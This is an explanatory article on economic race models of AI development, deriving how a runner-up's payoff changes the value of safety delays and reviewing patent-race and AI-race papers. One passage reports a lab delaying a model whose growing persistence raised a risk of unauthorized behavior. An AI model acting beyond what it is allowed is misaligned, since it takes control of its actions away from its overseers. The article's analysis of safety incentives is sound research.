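# Second-place payoffs and the cost of a safety delay in AI races

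## What a race model is and what a safety delay means in it

A race model is a mathematical description of rivals working toward the same goal, where each one's reward depends on the order in which they reach it. Economists wrote the best-known early versions in the late 1970s and early 1980s to study companies competing for a patent, and have since adapted the models to artificial intelligence. In the AI versions, the racers are companies or states building increasingly capable systems, and haste may cause an accident that ruins everyone.

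These models bear on the worry that a competitor will release first if a developer takes extra months to make its system safe. How bad that is depends on what the developer loses by coming second, which varies a good deal from one race to another.

### The parts of the model

Each racer makes a choice that affects how soon it finishes. In Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979), each firm decides only how much money to put into research at the outset. Its completion date is random, but a larger sum makes an early date more likely. In Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the racers are AI labs, and each chooses what share of its computing power goes to making models more capable. Halving that share from 50 to 25 percent delays a lab's arrival from 18 months to about 22 in Gan's baseline. The delay is only about four months because computing power keeps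 growing, so the slower lab has more chips when it reaches the later stages.

A racer does not know when its rival will finish. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) models this uncertainty for scientists racing to publish the same finding. A scientist in the model cannot see her competitor's progress, but she believes the competitor is equally likely to have started at any moment within a window around her own start, say up to ten months before or after. If both plan to work equally long, she has an even chance of finishing first. Each month she adds to her own plan lowers that chance by five percentage points, because a rival who started in one more of the twenty possible months would now finish before her. With a window of five months on either side, each extra month would lower her chance by ten points. If she is only half sure that a competitor exists, each extra month lowers her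 chance by half as much.

A race model also needs a payoff for arriving first and another for arriving later, though many models set the second to zero.

Models of dangerous technology add a catastrophe that can destroy the payoffs. In Gan's model, a catastrophe that starts at any one lab wipes out every lab's stakes. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) likewise assume that a disaster permanently cuts every firm's profits to zero, and that the risk depends on how far the leading firm has pushed the technology. A follower that slows down in their model therefore makes nobody safer while the leader continues. Only the leader can reduce the risk by slowing down, and it could lose its lead by doing so.

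### Hazard rates

The rival's arrival and the catastrophe could each happen in any month. The models describe both with a hazard rate, which is the chance per month that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. In Gan's example, a hazard of 1 percent a month adds up to 12 percent over a year, but the chance that the event happens within the year is about 11 percent, because each month's hazard applies only if the event has not already happened. In general, a constant hazard h over m months gives a probability of 1 − e^(−hm).

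The hazards of independent rivals add, so if two rivals each have a 1 percent chance per month of finishing, the hazard that either finishes is 2 percent per month. Loury used this property to show that a firm with hazard h, facing rivals whose hazards sum to a, finishes first with probability h/(h + a), provided that somebody finishes eventually.

A constant hazard is a strong assumption, though, because it implies that a firm's past research has no effect on its chance of success today. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, objected that such a contest is hardly a race, since no firm can pull ahead. They let the hazard rise with experience instead. In one of their examples, where the market cannot support two firms researching to the end and the follower cannot leap past the leader, an arbitrarily small head start is enough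 to make the follower give up. For a firm considering a delay, the tenth month of waiting is as risky as the first if its rival's hazard is constant, but riskier if that hazard is rising.

### Safety as delay

A safety delay is time that one racer adds before release to lower the chance that its system causes harm. For example, a developer with a system it could release today might wait while it tests the system, fixes the problems it finds and tightens security. Each month of delay lowers the chance of disaster but raises the chance that a rival releases first.

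Two companies delayed models over safety concerns in the autumn of 2026. In late September, OpenAI held back the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that the company's head of safety systems said it "didn't quite meet the bar" once OpenAI weighed that persistence against the risk of unauthorized behavior. Two months later, Anthropic put off training its latest model by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the time would go to improving security and alignment, which means getting a system to act in line with human values and intentions. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that no specific incident had prompted the decision. In a race model, delaying a release and delaying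 training have the same effect if they push back the arrival date by the same amount.

Suppose a rival's hazard of arriving is 5 percent a month, a figure chosen for illustration. If a developer that is ready now waits six weeks, the risk that the rival overtakes it is about 7 percent. If it waits six months, the risk is about 26 percent.

The benefit of delay is harder to estimate, because time alone does not make a system safe. In Gan's model, safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, and a year of it at the baseline rate cuts the hazard at every later stage of development to about 36 percent of what it would have been. But a lab that moves slowly also spends more months running systems that are already risky to use, and if it learned nothing about safety in the meantime, delay could only lengthen its exposure. With Gan's baseline numbers, the learning outweighs the added exposure.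 The baseline covers the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and a lab at full speed faces a 75 percent probability of catastrophe over that period. One month of delay lowers it to about 73 percent. The 75 percent comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan treats it as the top of a range, so the two-point drop only illustrates the mechanism rather than measuring the effect.

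The scientists in Hill and Stein's model face almost the same choice as an AI developer deciding whether to delay for safety. They wait because a project improves as it matures, though by less each month. A scientist's payoff is the project's potential value multiplied by the quality of the work and by her expected share of the credit. Replacing quality with the probability that no catastrophe occurs gives a fair first model of a safety delay, but it omits the harm to rivals. A scientist who rushes spoils only her own paper, whereas an AI developer that rushes may destroy its rival's payoff along with its own. Part of the benefit of waiting therefore goes to competitors, and a self-interested developer will give that part no weight.

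### Why the early models paid only the winner

Loury's firms compete for a flow of rewards "that will become available only to the first firm" to introduce the innovation, so the race is winner-take-all and every other firm gets nothing. In Loury's model, a firm commits all its research spending at the start. Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation*, added a running cost that stops as soon as somebody wins. This change reverses a main result of Loury's model, so that each firm spends more on research, rather than less, when more rivals enter. Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, studied how fast competing laboratories would go and found that competition in research could push innovation past the level that is best for society. The debate in these years was about costs, speed and the number of firms,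 while the loser's payoff stayed at zero.

Assuming that the runner-up gets nothing was reasonable for a patent. A US patent confers "the right to exclude others" from making, using or selling the invention, according to the statute quoted in *Patent Law and Managing Investments in Technology* (2017). The law also has to pick one holder when several inventors reach the same result. Justia's *How the First-to-File Rule Legally Affects Patent Applications* explains that US priority used to go to whoever invented first, and since 2013 has gone to whoever files first. Under either rule, the runner-up may have done identical work and still have no right to sell it.

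Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, gave a deeper reason for the winner-takes-all hypothesis. Knowledge does not wear out with use, so society gains nothing when somebody makes the same discovery a second time. They thought the pattern held roughly even without patents, since the first firm to develop a product often takes a large part of the market. But they called the hypothesis "merely an idealisation", because inferior inventions do earn something, though disproportionately little. Fudenberg and colleagues had similarly conceded in 1983 that a patent does not generally prevent imitation.

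The legal argument does not apply to AI, because a company that releases a powerful model first gains no right to stop others from releasing theirs. If an AI race is winner-take-all, the reason must be something other than patent law.

*A Dynamic Game of R and D* (Reinganum, 1982) is an early model in which the loser also receives a payoff. The innovator receives one reward, and an imitator, who can copy the innovation immediately and for free, receives a smaller one. Perfect patent protection is the special case in which the imitator's reward is zero, which Reinganum called "by far the case most commonly examined". When the imitator's reward rises, every firm does its research more slowly. Firms still do some research even when the two rewards are equal, because it is possible that no rival will ever succeed, leaving them nothing to imitate.

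This is an early form of the link between the second-place payoff and speed, but Reinganum's firms slow down to save on research costs. The model includes no danger, so a slower firm's product is no safer than a faster one's. Hill and Stein's model is closer to a safety delay because its scientists gain something by taking more time. It also drops the winner-take-all assumption, and Hill and Stein find that scientists spend less time on a project when the gap between the rewards for first and second place is larger.

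### What a late arrival may still earn

A developer that comes second in an AI race may still keep three kinds of value. The first is market share, because customers may buy the later product if it is better, cheaper or suited to a different use. The second is catch-up value, which a follower gains by learning from, copying or outspending the leader. Dasgupta and Maskin cite a history of the transistor according to which perhaps twenty-five organizations could have built one in the late 1940s knowing only that it was possible. The third is security, which matters most when the racers are states, since a country that arrives second may still be able to defend itself and run its own affairs.

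If no catastrophe occurs, a racer earns the first-place payoff, V1, for arriving first and the second-place payoff, V2, for arriving after a rival. The prize gap, V1 − V2, is the loss from arriving second instead of first. The second-place ratio, β, is V2 divided by V1. If first place is worth 100 and second place 40, the prize gap is 60 and β is 0.4. The gap equals (1 − β)V1, so for a given V1 it shrinks as β rises.

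β is 0 in a winner-take-all race and 1 where finishing order makes no difference. In Reinganum's model, β is the imitator's reward divided by the innovator's. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a model of two rival states, sets the payoff from a safe victory at 1 and from a safe defeat at 1 − W, so W is the prize gap and β is 1 − W. A value above 1 would mean coming second is better than coming first. Dasgupta and Maskin point out that if the participants know this in advance, they are in a war of attrition rather than a race, and each waits for the other to move.

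The size of β depends on which outcome is given a payoff of zero, and models usually choose catastrophe. A racer with a β of 0 is then as badly off when a rival wins safely as when the rival's system causes a catastrophe, which is implausible for most companies. Some models set the payoff after a catastrophe lower. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a leader whose system turns out to be misaligned bears a separate cost on top of losing its gains. In that model, even a follower with no market share is better off than it would be after a disaster.

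If the developer with the finished system waits a month, it gains some safety but takes on some extra risk of ending up with V2 instead of V1. That risk depends on how close the rival is. If the rival does overtake, the loss depends on the gap between the two prizes, and so, for a given first prize, on β.

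## The prize gap and the price of one month's delay

Suppose a lab could release its system today while one rival is still building a competing system. The rival has a constant hazard rate λ of finishing. If the lab waits d months to make its system safer, the probability that it still releases first is e^(−λd). With λ at 0.1 per month, that probability is 90 percent after one month, 55 percent after six and 30 percent after a year.

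### Deriving the price

The lab earns V1 if it is still first when it releases and V2 if the rival has overtaken it. Its average prize is therefore

V2 + e^(−λd)(V1 − V2).

The lab receives at least V2 however long it waits, so only the prize gap is at risk. Two more factors complete the calculation. The lab's own system causes a catastrophe with probability p(d), in which case the lab earns nothing, and income that comes later is worth less, at a discount rate of r a month. The expected payoff from a delay of d months is

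U(d) = e^(−rd) × (1 − p(d)) × [V2 + e^(−λd)(V1 − V2)].

Gan builds an AI lab's payoff from the same three factors: the chance of survival, discounting and an expected prize.

To see what waiting costs, leave the gain in safety aside for a moment. The rival arrives at a rate of λ per month, and if it does, the lab loses V1 − V2. Discounting takes a further r per month from V1. Delay therefore costs λ(V1 − V2) + rV1 per month at the start. Dividing by V1 gives the price of the first month as a fraction of the first-place payoff:

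λ(1 − β) + r.

If λ = 0.1 and r = 0.0025 (Gan's discount rate, about 3 percent a year), a lab that waits initially loses 10.25 percent of V1 per month in a winner-take-all race, 5.25 percent if β is 0.5, 2.25 percent if β is 0.8, and 0.25 percent if finishing order makes no difference. Over the whole first month, the winner-take-all lab loses slightly less, 9.7 percent. Discounting hardly matters unless β is close to 1.

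The loss from delay depends on the hazard multiplied by the gap, so it is small when either is small. A lab in a winner-take-all race against a distant rival with a hazard of 1 percent a month loses 1.25 percent from the first month of delay, which is less than a lab with a β of 0.8 loses when its rival's hazard is 10 percent. If the rival cannot finish within a year, a lab that waits during that year loses only the discount rate, even at a β of 0.

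### The best delay in a worked example

Whether a month's delay is worth what the lab gives up depends on how much safer it makes the release. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent if the lab releases now and that each month of work removes about a tenth of the remaining risk. After d months of delay, the chance is then p(d) = 0.2e^(−0.1d), which falls to 11 percent after six months and 6 percent after a year.

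At the start, safety work raises the chance of survival by 2 percentage points a month. Because that chance starts at 80 percent, this is a growth rate of 2.5 percent a month. The lab gains by waiting if this rate exceeds the price of one month's delay. With the numbers above, that happens only if β is greater than 0.775.

Both sides of the comparison shrink as the months pass. Each further month removes less danger, because less is left. The price falls too, because the rival has more probably arrived already, leaving less of a lead to protect. After d months the price is

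r + λ(1 − β)e^(−λd) / [β + (1 − β)e^(−λd)],

and the best delay ends when the growth rate of survival has dropped to that level.

| Second-place ratio (β) | Price of the first month | Best delay | Chance of catastrophe from the lab's system | Chance that the rival arrives first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.25% | none | 20% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 5.25% | none | 20% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 2.25% | 2 months | 16% | 19% |
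| 0.9 | 1.25% | 14 months | 5% | 76% |
| 1 | 0.25% | 21 months | 2% | 88% |

Raising β from 0 to 0.7 doesn't change the best delay, but raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 lengthens the best delay from two months to 14. In that upper range, the price of one month's delay falls nearly as fast as the safety gain, so a small change in β moves the point where they meet by many months. The payoffs change much less. At a β of 0.8, the two-month delay raises the lab's expected payoff from 80.0 to 80.2 percent of V1, so the lab is nearly indifferent to delaying. At 0.9, the 14-month delay raises it to 85 percent, even though the lab will probably come second.

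Models of risky or hurried research often compare two rates in this way. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that treats its rival's technology as fixed keeps advancing its own only as long as its profits grow, in proportional terms, faster than the hazard of disaster.

None of these delays is an estimate for a real lab. The safety curve matters as much as β, and nobody has measured it. If each month of work cut the danger twice as fast, delay would become worthwhile at a β of about 0.53 instead of 0.78. How the lab uses the delay can make that much difference. In one calibrated scenario in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a pause that moves research computing power to safety work makes safety knowledge grow 2.16 times as fast as usual. The same paper shows that a fixed curve is too simple, because stronger models can make safety research more productive. A month of safety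 work may therefore achieve more later in development, but waiting for better tools leaves the earlier stages less protected.

### When the rival's system is dangerous too

The formula's largest omission is the possibility that the rival's system also causes a catastrophe. How this affects the lab's choice depends on whether finishing first would prevent that catastrophe.

If the rival will eventually release its system whatever the lab does, the added danger lowers the lab's payoff by the same proportion for every length of delay. The best length of delay does not change, because hurrying would not remove the danger.

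But finishing first might keep the rival from releasing at all, for example because the rival gives up. Coming second then carries a risk that coming first avoids. If the rival's system has a probability q of causing a catastrophe, the second-place payoff falls to (1 − q)V2, and the lab should replace β with (1 − q)β. With q at 20 percent, a β of 0.9 falls to 0.72, and the best delay drops from 14 months to none. A developer that thinks it is more careful than its rivals can use this reasoning to justify rushing, but the argument fails if the rivals release anyway.

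Some AI race models include a version of this dependence. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman as one in which the loser's payoff depends on how much safety the winner chose.

The formula also omits the benefit of a lab's caution to others. In Gan's calibrated race between three labs, one month of delay lowers a lab's expected payoff by 2.75 percent, with 0.25 points due to discounting and 2.5 to the lower chance of winning the commercial prize. Each lab accounts for only a third of the total danger, so delaying alone reduces the danger by a third as much as a joint delay would. A lab therefore accepts another month only if a month's delay by all three would cut the cumulative hazard by at least 0.083, three times the lab's own proportional loss of 0.0275.

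The delay may change the rival's hazard. In Gan's model, when one lab slows down slightly, its rivals also slow down if the prize is large compared with what every lab keeps regardless of who wins, and speed up if the prize is relatively small. Gan's baseline lies exactly on the boundary between these cases, so a slight slowdown by one lab doesn't change its rivals' speed.

A further simplification makes delay look less attractive than it is. In the formula, the lab chooses its delay in advance and keeps to it whatever the rival does. A lab that can see the rival's release would do better to adjust. Once the rival has released, the lab can no longer come first, so with the numbers above it would keep working until month 21, provided that releasing even later did not reduce V2. If the rival had not released, the lab would release after about four months at a β of 0.8 and a little over eight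 at 0.9. If the lab can adjust in this way, some delay would be worthwhile at any β above 0.67. The threshold is lower because a lab that falls behind can use the extra time to make its system safer, which makes second place more valuable.

### The gap and the level of the payoffs

A larger prize for the winner does not by itself make delay less worthwhile. If first place is worth 100 and second place 80, multiplying both by ten makes the prize gap ten times as large, but it also multiplies what a catastrophe would destroy by ten. β stays at 0.8, and the best delay is still two months. The formula therefore doesn't support the claim that a lab must rush simply because the stakes are enormous.

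Adding the same sum to both payoffs, by contrast, can make a short delay worthwhile. In a winner-take-all race for a prize of 100, with the numbers from the worked example, a lab that delays initially gains 2 a month through safety and loses 8.2, almost all of it from the risk of losing the lead. Adding 400 to each payoff makes first place worth 500 and second place 400. The gap is still 100, so the loss from that risk is unchanged. The loss from discounting is slightly larger, which brings the total loss to 9 a month. But the safety gain rises to 10 a month, because a catastrophe would destroy five times as much.

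The added sum stands for anything that a racer keeps whether it finishes first or second but loses in a catastrophe, such as an existing business or the lives of its staff. In Gan's model, this sum is an enterprise value that every lab keeps if no catastrophe occurs, and the winner also gets a prize worth three times as much. The loser then has a quarter of what the winner has, so β would be 0.25 if the first lab to arrive always took the prize, but in Gan's model arriving early only improves a lab's odds of winning it.

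The same reasoning changes how one should read a race between states. Besides its payoffs of 1 for a safe victory and 1 − W for a safe defeat, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* gives a catastrophe a payoff of −C. If the catastrophe is the zero point, as in the formula here, a safe victory is worth 1 + C and a safe defeat 1 − W + C. The second-place ratio is then

β = 1 − W/(1 + C).

β can be high even in a race that looks winner-take-all. When W = 1, a safe defeat has a payoff of 0, but if a catastrophe is four times as bad as a safe victory is good, β is 0.8, because the defeated state has still avoided a much worse outcome.

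In the model, a racing state that wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and a pausing state that wins has none. When the two states are equally capable and there is little uncertainty about what it takes to build the system, pausing while the rival races on cuts a state's chance of winning from 50 to 18 percent. Pausing is then the better choice if β is at least 0.90. This requires a catastrophe to be at least 8.9 times as bad as a safe victory is good if the winner's advantage, W, is 1, and 5.9 times if W is 0.7. A smaller winner's advantage therefore makes pausing rational at a lower estimate of the damage.

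### Hill and Stein's model of maturation

The racing scientists in Hill and Stein's model face the same trade-off, with the quality of the work in place of the chance of survival. Write P for a project's potential value and Q(m) for its quality after m months of work. The first team to finish receives a share θ1 of the project's value, and the second team receives a smaller share θ2. If π is the chance of finishing first, a scientist chooses m to maximize

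e^(−rm) × P × Q(m) × [πθ1 + (1 − π)θ2].

The bracket, her expected share of the credit, plays the same part as the average prize in the lab's formula.

Hill and Stein's appendix derives the point at which she should stop. If a competitor has entered the race with probability g, the window of possible starting dates is Δ months on either side of her own, and both plan to work about equally long, each extra month lowers her chance of finishing first by g/(2Δ). When that happens she loses the difference between the two shares, θ1 − θ2. The extra month also costs her r through discounting, and it raises the value of the project at the rate Q′(m)/Q(m), where Q′ is the improvement in quality per month. She stops when the gain equals the two costs, with the lost credit measured as a fraction of the credit she expects:

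Q′(m)/Q(m) = r + [g/(2Δ)] × (θ1 − θ2) / [πθ1 + (1 − π)θ2].

In equilibrium the two scientists wait equally long, so π is 1 − g/2. Writing β for θ2/θ1 turns the condition into

Q′(m)/Q(m) = r + g(1 − β) / (Δ[2 − g(1 − β)]).

The right-hand side is the scientist's expected loss from waiting another month, as a fraction of her expected credit. A wider prize gap raises this fraction because she loses more credit if her competitor beats her and has less expected credit to begin with. The left-hand side falls as the project matures, because improvement slows down. When the right-hand side is higher, the two sides become equal earlier, so she publishes while the work is still improving quickly.

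If a competitor has certainly entered and the window is ten months on either side, competition reduces the scientist's expected credit by 10 percent for each month of delay at a β of 0, 3.3 percent at 0.5 and 1.1 percent at 0.8. The lab in the worked example lost 10, 5 and 2 percent. The scientist loses less when β is between 0 and 1 because she may already be behind without knowing it, in which case another month's delay doesn't affect her priority. In a winner-take-all race this advantage disappears, because the chance that she is already behind also halves her expected credit.

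If the two shares are equal, discounting is her only reason to finish sooner, and she works until quality grows no faster than the discount rate r. She would do the same if she had no competitor. A planner who cared about the research but not about who did it would choose the same length of time, so in this model competition for credit causes the entire loss of quality.

In equilibrium, a scientist who expects her competitor to work for an extra month will also work longer, but by less than a month, so one racer's safety delay is only partly matched by the other. The equilibrium condition holds only if the window is wide enough. If the two start almost together, competition would push the time spent on the work toward zero, and a scientist would do better to take her full time and hope that no competitor had entered. The condition therefore cannot describe two racers who both know that they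 are almost level.

### Why larger prizes can still cause haste

The potential P multiplies both payoffs, as in the scaling example above, so it cancels out of the condition for stopping. A project's greater importance is therefore not in itself a reason to hurry.

Yet Hill and Stein predict that scientists will rush the most important projects most, because P affects how many people compete. Before the race, each scientist decides how much to invest in getting the project started. A more valuable project attracts more investment, so each scientist is more likely to face a competitor. In a winner-take-all race with a ten-month window, raising the chance of a competitor from one half to certainty triples the competitive part of the price, from 3.3 to 10 percent a month. Very large prizes could likewise shorten delays in an AI race by attracting more developers, or more money for the existing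 ones, which would raise λ.

A larger second prize reduces the pressure to rush, but it also attracts entrants, which adds to that pressure. In Hill and Stein's model, the second effect never fully offsets the first. The expected loss from a month's delay depends on g(1 − β), the chance of having a competitor times the relative gap between the prizes. If a higher β attracted so many competitors that this product rose, scientists would hurry more and expect less credit, so fewer would enter. That contradicts the assumption, so the product must fall as β rises, and the work must take longer.

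### When the loser gets nothing

In *Researcher's Dilemma*, Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti (2017) studied the same choice in a race where whoever discloses second gets nothing. Two researchers have breakthroughs at random times and keep them secret, and each decides how long to develop the idea before disclosing it. The model is also meant to cover products. One motivating case is a pharmaceutical company deciding how many tests to run on a new drug. More tests make the drug safer but give a competitor time to reach the market.

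Let L(m) be the present value of finishing first after m months of development. If breakthroughs arrive at a constant rate λ, and the opponent always waits equally long after one, the opponent's disclosures also arrive at the rate λ. The best time to disclose is when

L′(m)/L(m) = λ.

L already includes discounting, so when β is 0, the value of the work before discounting must grow at λ + r to offset the loss from delay. For a given hazard and discount rate, this required growth rate is higher at β = 0 than at any other value of β between 0 and 1.

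Because the model fixes the loser's payoff at zero, it can't be used to study the effect of a better second prize, but it does show how other terms matter. The hazard is multiplied by the number of opponents, so a second opponent doubles it. If breakthroughs become more frequent over time, later researchers spend less time on their ideas than earlier ones did. Bobtcheff and colleagues also find that researchers wait longer on projects whose value grows faster with development. Similarly, safety work that reduces the danger quickly justifies a longer delay for an AI lab, even in a winner-take-all race.

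Their result for unequal opponents is relevant to a leading lab because the stronger competitor in their model is also the more careful one. A researcher who has breakthroughs more often than her opponent has a lower risk of losing the race, so she lets her ideas mature for longer, while her slower opponent has to hurry.

The constant-rate case comes from earlier work that became *Patent Rights and Innovation Disclosure* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2016). In its model, firms compete in a series of patent races in which each innovation builds on the last. A firm that loses one race may compete in the next, so losing does not leave it with nothing. Firms can still stop their research too soon for fear that a rival will patent first. When Hopenhayn and Squintani fitted the model to the US seed-breeding industry of the late 1980s, the socially best research time was 43 percent longer than the time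 firms took.

They then tested the effect of weaker patents, which reduce the winner's reward. With the number of firms held fixed, weaker patents led to longer research, but social welfare rose by only 5 percent. Weakening patents until the industry could support two firms instead of four raised welfare by 46 percent. Most of the improvement in that industry therefore came from having fewer rivals rather than from the smaller prize.

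## Winner-take-all prizes and what AI race models pay the loser

The best-known models of AI races differ in the payoff they assign to a developer that comes second. In one, the loser's payoff can lie anywhere between the value of winning and the value of a catastrophe. In another, the loser keeps what it earned from customers during the race but gets none of the final prize. In both models, how much safety a developer gives up depends heavily on the loser's payoff, so a result for a winner-take-all race may not hold for other races.

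### Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams competing to build the first AI, and later papers treat it as foundational. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The probability that this AI is safe equals the winning team's safety level, regardless of the other teams' precautions, and an unsafe AI causes a disaster.

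A team receives 1 if it wins and its AI is safe, 1 − e if another team wins and that team's AI is safe, and 0 in a disaster. Enmity, e, is how much worse a team finds a rival's safe victory than its own. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

The model therefore includes a second-place payoff. V1 is 1, V2 is 1 − e, the prize gap is e, and β is 1 − e. A race with e = 1 is winner-take-all. The enmity parameter, e, need not reflect hostility. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* suggests that e may be low because the first-mover advantage is weak, and shows that an agreement to share profits would lower it. The same idea appears in models of rival states, such as *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022).

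Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader's capability exceeds the runner-up's by Δ. If the leader chooses a safety level s, the runner-up can overtake it only by choosing a level below s − Δ. Winning in this way is worth at most s − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The runner-up has no reason to overtake if

(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ,

which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without being overtaken, so it chooses s = Δ/e, or total safety if Δ is at least as large as e.

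If e is 1, a leader that is ahead by 0.2 chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. If it chose 0.5 instead, the runner-up could win with a safety level just under 0.3, for an expected payoff of nearly 0.3 instead of nothing. If e is 0.25, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.8, and the chance of disaster is 20 percent. The runner-up could still overtake by choosing a level just under 0.6, but its expected payoff would be just under 0.6, compared with 0.6 for staying second, because a safe defeat is worth 0.75 and happens 80 percent of the time.

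The formula also gives the length of delay the leader can accept. Suppose each month of safety work raises s by 0.1, so a lead of 0.2 is worth two months. At e = 1, the leader can spend exactly its two-month lead on safety. At e = 0.25, it can spend eight months, because the runner-up also prefers to spend about six months on safety rather than rush to overtake it.

If e is 0, a team values a rival's safe victory as much as its own. The runner-up could overtake the leader only by being less careful than the leader, which would raise the chance of disaster and gain it nothing. No team has a reason to cut safety, and the leader can choose total safety however small its lead. With a lead of 0.2, the same is true for any e up to 0.2, which means any β of at least 0.8.

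When the two best teams are exactly level, however, the formula gives no safety for any e above 0. Each team can win by being slightly less careful than the other, so they undercut each other until neither takes any precautions. This result depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins, however small the lead.

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the risk averaged over all possible leads. With two teams and a μ of 1, their formula gives a 67 percent chance of disaster when e is 1, 42 percent when e is 0.5 and 10 percent when e is 0.1. With five teams and an e of 1, the chance is 83 percent, because the two best teams are likely to be closer together. A larger μ reduces the risk because capability then matters more and a team gains less by cutting safety.

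Their most surprising result is that a race can be safer when teams know less. If no team knows anybody's capability, including its own, the risk for two teams is 50 percent rather than 67 percent at an e of 1, and zero at an e of 0.5. A team that does not know whether it is close to a rival has less to gain from a small cut in safety than one that knows it is only just behind. In both cases, a smaller prize gap makes the race safer.

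### Han and colleagues' model

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, nobody earns anything until the race is over. In *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), developers also earn money during the race. The race has T rounds of development, and in each round two developers share a market benefit b in proportion to their speed. The first to complete all the rounds also wins a prize B, which they split if they finish together.

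A safe developer moves at speed 1 and pays a cost k for precautions in each round. An unsafe developer pays nothing and moves at a higher speed v, but with probability p a setback wipes out everything it has earned. The model also includes a chance that somebody detects the unsafe work, in which case the developer loses that round's income. If that chance is zero, the average payoffs per round are as follows.

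| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe developer | B/(2T) + b/2 − k | b/(v + 1) − k |
| Unsafe developer | (1 − p)[vB/T + vb/(v + 1)] | (1 − p)[vB/(2T) + b/2] |

In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020), a safe developer with an unsafe rival loses the race and gets none of the prize B. Its only benefit is the market income from each round. The race is therefore closer to winner-take-all when b is small relative to B/T, the prize per round.

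In the first case, the prize is so large that b and k hardly matter. A safe developer facing an unsafe rival gets almost nothing, so it does better by cutting safety unless a setback is nearly certain. If the rival is safe, the developer does better by cutting safety when (1 − p)v is greater than ½, because it gives up half the prize for a risky chance at winning all of it sooner. If unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast (v = 1.5), this condition holds when the setback probability p is below 67 percent.

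Han and colleagues assume that developers tend to copy whichever strategy is earning more. Safe behavior then spreads more easily than unsafe behavior if it earns more against a rival that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. When the prize dominates, this requires

p > 1 − 1/(3v),

or 78 percent when v is 1.5. Yet two safe developers earn more than two unsafe ones whenever p is greater than 1 − 1/v, which is 33 percent. For any probability between 33 and 78 percent, developers drift toward unsafe work although they would all be better off if everybody were safe. Competition from more developers widens this range. With five of them, the upper limit rises to 94 percent.

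Market income weakens the temptation, because a developer that loses the race still earns something. The table below applies the payoffs above to a race with a prize worth 100 per round, a safety cost of 1 and a v of 1.5. Its first row uses the values of b and B/T that Han and colleagues chose for a short race. β is a safe loser's earnings divided by the earnings of an unsafe winner that has no setback.

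| Market benefit per round (b) | Second-place ratio (β) | Unsafe work pays against a safe rival if p is below | Unsafe work pays against an unsafe rival if p is below | Safe behavior spreads more easily if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.00 | 67% | 99% | 78% |
| 100 | 0.19 | 53% | 69% | 59% |
| 1,000 | 0.53 | 27% | 31% | 28% |
| 10,000 | 0.65 | 18% | 21% | 19% |

The largest change is in how a developer best responds to an unsafe rival. When the market benefit is 4, the developer does better to cut safety even if a setback is 98 percent likely. When the benefit is 1,000, it does better to stay safe whenever a setback is more than 31 percent likely, even though it will certainly lose the prize. Some incentive to cut safety remains however large the benefit becomes, because the faster developer also takes a larger share of the market.

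Han and colleagues also change the balance by making the race longer. They raise the number of rounds from 100 to a million while keeping B at 10,000, b at 4 and the safety cost at 1, so the prize per round falls from 100 to 0.01. Without detection, the threshold for safe behavior to spread falls only from 78 to 64 percent, because precautions still cost each safe developer half of its market income. If safety were free, the threshold in the long race would be 18 percent. A better second-place payoff therefore makes developers less inclined to rush, but they may still neglect safety to save money.

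Developers that respond to each other do better in long races. Han and colleagues include a strategy that is safe in the first round and then copies the rival's previous move. In a very long race, this strategy spreads more easily than unsafe work at any setback probability above 25 percent, because the developer gives up market share for only one round before it matches its rival's speed. In a short race, the threshold is still 78 percent, because by the time the developer responds, its rival has a head start large enough to win the entire prize.

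In these calculations, a setback hurts only the developer that took the risk. A catastrophe would hurt its rival too, so Han and colleagues also study a version in which the safe rival loses its payoff. The change makes hardly any difference in a short race, because a safe developer that loses the race earns almost nothing anyway. In a long race, it raises the threshold for the copying strategy from 25 to 50 percent, because safe developers lose some of their advantage when they share the damage that others cause.

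The paper also concludes that society may sometimes need to encourage risk-taking in long races. That conclusion is hard to apply to catastrophic risk, because the paper measures welfare by the developers' average payoff and leaves out harm to everyone else.

Later work has varied who competes with whom. Cimpeanu and colleagues find that unsafe work becomes rarer in almost all conditions if a few developers have many direct competitors and most have few. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) takes the game into the laboratory, where human players compete for a single final prize.

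### Who enters a winner-take-all race

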